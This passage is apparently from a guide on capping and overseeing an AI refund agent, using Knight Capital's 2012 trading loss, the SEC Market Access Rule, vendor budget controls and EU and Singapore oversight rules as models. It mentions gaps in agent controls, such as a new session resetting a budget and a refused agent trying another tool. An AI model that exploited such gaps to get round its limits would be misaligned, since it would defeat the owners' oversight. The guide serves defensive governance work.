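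This is a sensible choice for a limit that a manager has signed. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly every request, so a "continue" button would probably stop very few runs. But Docker's stop has two gaps. The software checks the budget only between the agent's turns, so a tool call that has already started will finish. A new session also begins with a fresh budget, so anyone who can open one can carry on without editing anything.

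When a Camunda agent reaches its maximum number of model calls, it produces an error, which by default creates an incident for someone to resolve. Camunda recommends catching the error and sending the customer's case to a human reviewer instead, so that the business process doesn't fail when the agent stops.

The shop can combine the two. The stop on refunds stays in place until the owner lifts it, and each open conversation goes to a member of staff with the order, the amount requested and the reason for the stop.

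### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, software at the US broker Knight Capital built up share positions that eventually cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how a missing stop condition let a small installation error cause such a large loss.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. An old part of its code, unused since 2003, had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function and didn't retest the old code. In 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When orders of a new type reached the eighth server, they activated the old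 code, which could no longer detect that an order was complete. The router made 4 million trades, in more than 397 million shares, for 212 customer orders.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account in which the unwanted shares collected, but no software blocked orders when the account passed it. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. The firm's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

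Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened. They had no written procedure for such an incident, and the technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then developed the same fault. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

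### The limit owner's duties

The shop's limit owner is its manager, who has five duties:

- Accept the loss in writing, as an amount in dollars.
- Answer each flag within the reaction time, which the shop sets at 30 minutes.
- Name a deputy with the same information and the same power to stop the agent.
- Approve or refuse increases in the limit.
- Authorise restarts.

A team mailbox can't do this job because it can't accept a loss, and everyone who reads it can assume that a colleague has replied. On the morning of Knight's loss, its systems sent a group of staff 97 emails about the fault, starting 89 minutes before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. That is a good reason to send flags by a separate route and require a named person to acknowledge each one.

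Before a restart, the owner should know why the agent stopped, what happened to the refunds in progress and whether the gateway has kept its total. On the day of the kettle claims, the owner would check how many of the kettles had reached the warehouse. If most had, the claims would probably be genuine and the agent could resume when the 24-hour total allowed. If few had, the owner could require a warehouse scan before each refund and restart with a maximum of $100 per refund for the first day.

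The owner should also ask whether the same kind of fault could appear elsewhere. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. The firm changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't review its wider protection against erroneous orders.

The agent's developer shouldn't be able to raise the limit. A developer's job is to make the agent complete its work, so a limit that stops it looks like a fault to fix. If one person can change both the agent and its maximum, a single bad release can also break both. Docker's rule that someone must edit the configuration gives no protection if the developer is the person who normally edits it. The shop can let its developer read the limit and propose a new one, but allow only the owner's and deputy's logins to put it into effect.

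In IMDA's case study, the consulting firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility in a similar way for an agent that drafts reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and human oversight, a separate risk team advises on controls, and the technical team builds and monitors the software.

### The Market Access Rule as a model

Brokers like Knight already had a legal duty to keep such limits. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The codified rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), contains duties that the refund shop can copy almost line by line.

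| Duty of a US broker | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer or the firm above a pre-set total | The gateway checks the total before each refund |
| Reject orders of the wrong size or price, and apparent duplicates | A $500 cap and a unique reference for each refund |
| Keep financial controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control | Only the owner or deputy can raise the maximum |
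| Review the controls at least once a year, and have the chief executive certify them | The owner signs again every six months, after a drill |

The rule lets brokers set their own limits. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker must use reasonable business judgment and be prepared to show why it chose those limits. A broker may use another company's software to enforce them, but it can't simply take the supplier's word that the software works. Only the broker may adjust the limits during the day.

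FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, found firms that let a trading venue set their thresholds, and some of them weren't sure what those thresholds were. A shop makes the same mistake when it accepts the default limit in its vendor's software.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for Knight in its first case under the rule. One violation was in the chief executive's certificate, which said that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. The wording was accidental, and the chief executive hadn't noticed it. Similarly, a manager who signs a vague statement about "appropriate safeguards" for an agent hasn't accepted any particular loss. The rule still has its own section in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

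The comparison with agents holds because both kinds of software can repeat small, ordinary-looking actions faster than people can react. Checking each action against a total before it happens limits the damage, whether the cause is a language model or a forgotten piece of code.

The comparison with Knight fails in other respects. A share order has a price and a quantity, but an agent may also send messages or delete records, and nobody can add up that harm in dollars. Knight's router repeated one fault, whereas an agent that is refused may try a different tool. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions because it could sell the shares again, while a wrongful refund may be a total loss. The shop's maximum protects only the shop, whereas the Market Access Rule exists partly to protect other investors.

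The shop can stop its refund agent on weaker evidence than a broker would need to disconnect in the middle of trading, because stopping the agent only delays customers' refunds. A broker that disconnects may be left holding shares whose price is moving.

### Temporary increases

Sometimes the limit stops an agent that is working properly. The data-storage company Snowflake describes a procedure for such cases in its documentation, *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*. The customer sets a monthly budget for an agent, and the software withdraws access when spending reaches 100% of it. An administrator can then restore access for some users, for example during earnings season. At 200%, the software withdraws access again as a hard stop.

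A second stop is already in place when the administrator lifts the first, so an exception can't turn into unlimited spending. Restoring access for a few users also limits who can spend the extra money.

The percentages and the timing suit running costs better than refunds. Doubling the shop's maximum would allow $40,000 a day, which is $15,000 more than the shop can afford to lose. Snowflake can also take up to eight hours to enforce a budget, or two with a faster option. At the shop's fastest permitted rate of about $4,000 an hour, refunds could reach roughly $32,000 in eight hours.

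The shop's second stop is therefore $25,000, the most the manager said it could lose in a day. On the day of the kettle claims, the owner could raise the maximum from $20,000 to $25,000 for those orders only, until 8 p.m. The separate refund account had held $22,000 that morning and had $2,000 left, so the bookkeeper would also have to add $3,000, and the increase would need two people. Nobody was allowed to lift the second stop that day.

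Temporary increases tend to stay in place after the reason for them has passed. FINRA advises brokers to document why they adjusted a threshold and to make sure it returns to its earlier value. The gateway should restore the earlier maximum automatically at the time the owner entered. If refunds over the past 24 hours total $23,000 when the maximum returns to $20,000, the gateway refuses all further refunds until enough of the older ones have passed out of the 24-hour period to make room under the maximum.

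Snowflake also shows customers how to restore access automatically when a new month's budget begins. This is convenient when the agent has only used up its allowance. But if the agent was stopped because of a fault or suspected fraud, the automatic reset would restart it on the first of the month even if nobody had found the cause.

### What the law asks of human overseers

Two articles of the EU's AI Act cover human oversight, and both apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, is addressed mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems. Providers must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, which includes being able to interrupt them and bring them to a safe halt.

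Article 26 covers deployers, the companies that use high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. These must be "natural persons", so a mailbox does not meet the requirement. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The law also sets what amounts to a stop condition. If using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, deployers must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains.

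Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. In general, the rules cover a system in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

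National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of Annex III uses. An agent that only pays refunds for a shop almost certainly falls outside Annex III. If the agent also decided which customers could pay by instalments, the shop would need legal advice, because that may count as assessing credit.

Singapore has no such waiting period because its framework is guidance. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, and IMDA last updated it on 5 June. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

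IMDA recommends explicitly dividing responsibility among senior managers, product teams, security staff and users, and preparing ways to take a faulty agent offline. It also recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments. The framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which is how the shop handles refunds, although a strict reading of the payments example would require approval of every refund.

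The framework goes further than the shop in checking the people who oversee agents. It recommends measuring how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they reply, since very few rejections or very fast replies may mean they approve everything. The shop could review its owner's replies to flags in the same way.

### A complete limit record

The shop and the people in this record are fictional. Everything the owner accepts fits on one page, so she can read it before signing and find it during an incident.

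| Refund agent | Limit record |
|---|---|
| What counts | Refunds, store credit, vouchers and replacement goods at face value, paid or reserved, in all conversations |
| Operating limit | $12,000 in any 24 hours ($16,300 in January); $300,000 in any 30 days |
| Hard maximum | $20,000 in any 24 hours |
| Smaller limits | $500 per refund and per order, never above the order's price; $1,000 per customer in 30 days; $1,000 in any 15 minutes |
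| Accepted loss | $20,000 in any 24 hours; if the gateway fails, the $22,000 in the refund account before its next top-up |
| Not covered | Wrongful refusals, disclosure of private data and small daily errors; staff check 20 refunds a day. Running costs have a separate record |
| Limit owner | Ruth Adler, manager |
| Deputy | Imran Sayed, assistant manager |
| Flags | By phone to Adler, then to Sayed after 30 minutes (20 in January) |
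| Stops all refunds | A refusal at the hard maximum; five failed payments in a row; a recall or security warning; expiry of this record; no answer from Adler or Sayed within an hour (40 minutes in January); any employee's decision |
| Stops one conversation | Ten tool calls without a refund or handover; three refusals on one order |
| After a stop | The gateway refuses new refunds and keeps its total; software settles refunds under way; staff answer waiting customers by noon the next working day |
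| Restart | Adler or Sayed, with the reason in writing |
| Temporary increase | Adler or Sayed, to no more than $25,000 and for no more than 24 hours |
| Refund account | Lena Fisk, bookkeeper, tops it up to $22,000 each morning; extra money only for an approved increase |
| No power to change limits | Joel Marsh, developer; the agent |
| Review | At the fourth crossing of the 24-hour operating limit in 12 months, and after every stop of all refunds |
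| Valid | 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027 |
| Signature | "I accept the losses stated above. Ruth Adler" |

Reply times are shorter in January because the higher operating limit leaves only $3,700 of headroom. At the fastest permitted rate, the agent could use that up in 45 minutes, before the usual hour for a reply had passed. With a 40-minute limit on replies, the agent stops at $19,300 or less if nobody answers the flag.

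### A drill that breaks something

When Knight's staff reviewed their controls in 2011, they listed the existing ones and confirmed that these worked as intended, but they didn't consider what would happen if the order router itself malfunctioned. A useful drill therefore includes a malfunction of this kind.

The shop runs its drill on a copy of the gateway with a separate refund account that holds $110. Marsh sets up the copy with an operating limit of $60 and a maximum of $100, and the refunds go to the shop's own bank cards. Adler and Sayed know the week of the drill but not the hour.

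1. The agent pays six refunds of $10. The total is $60, and nobody should receive a flag. The seventh refund takes it to $70, and Adler's phone should ring.
2. Adler notes the time and deliberately doesn't answer. Sayed should receive the flag after 30 minutes and also leaves it unanswered. After an hour, the gateway should stop all refunds.
3. Marsh tries to restart the agent and to raise the maximum to $200 with his own login. Both attempts should fail. Adler then restarts it, and the total should still be $70.
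4. During the eighth refund, Marsh shuts down the software after the ledger entry and before the payment. The ledger should show $10 owed, and the payment provider should have no record of a payment. When the software starts again, it should pay the refund exactly once.
5. The agent pays two more refunds, bringing the total to $100. It then requests a refund of $1. The gateway should refuse it, stop all refunds and pass the conversation to staff. A request for a $1 voucher should fail too.
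6. Fisk compares the gateway's total, the ledger and the provider's statement. All three should show ten refunds totalling $100, and the account should contain $10.

If any step fails, the real agent stays stopped until Marsh has fixed the fault and the shop has repeated the drill. The copy can differ from the live system, so Marsh also compares the rules in both and checks that the live gateway is set to block refunds, not just log them.

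The drill doesn't show how quickly Adler responds when she isn't expecting a call. To measure that, Fisk sends an unannounced test flag once a quarter, at least once on a Sunday evening, and notes how long the answer takes. If neither Adler nor Sayed answers within the time in the record, the shop has to name someone who can or lower the rate at which the agent may pay.
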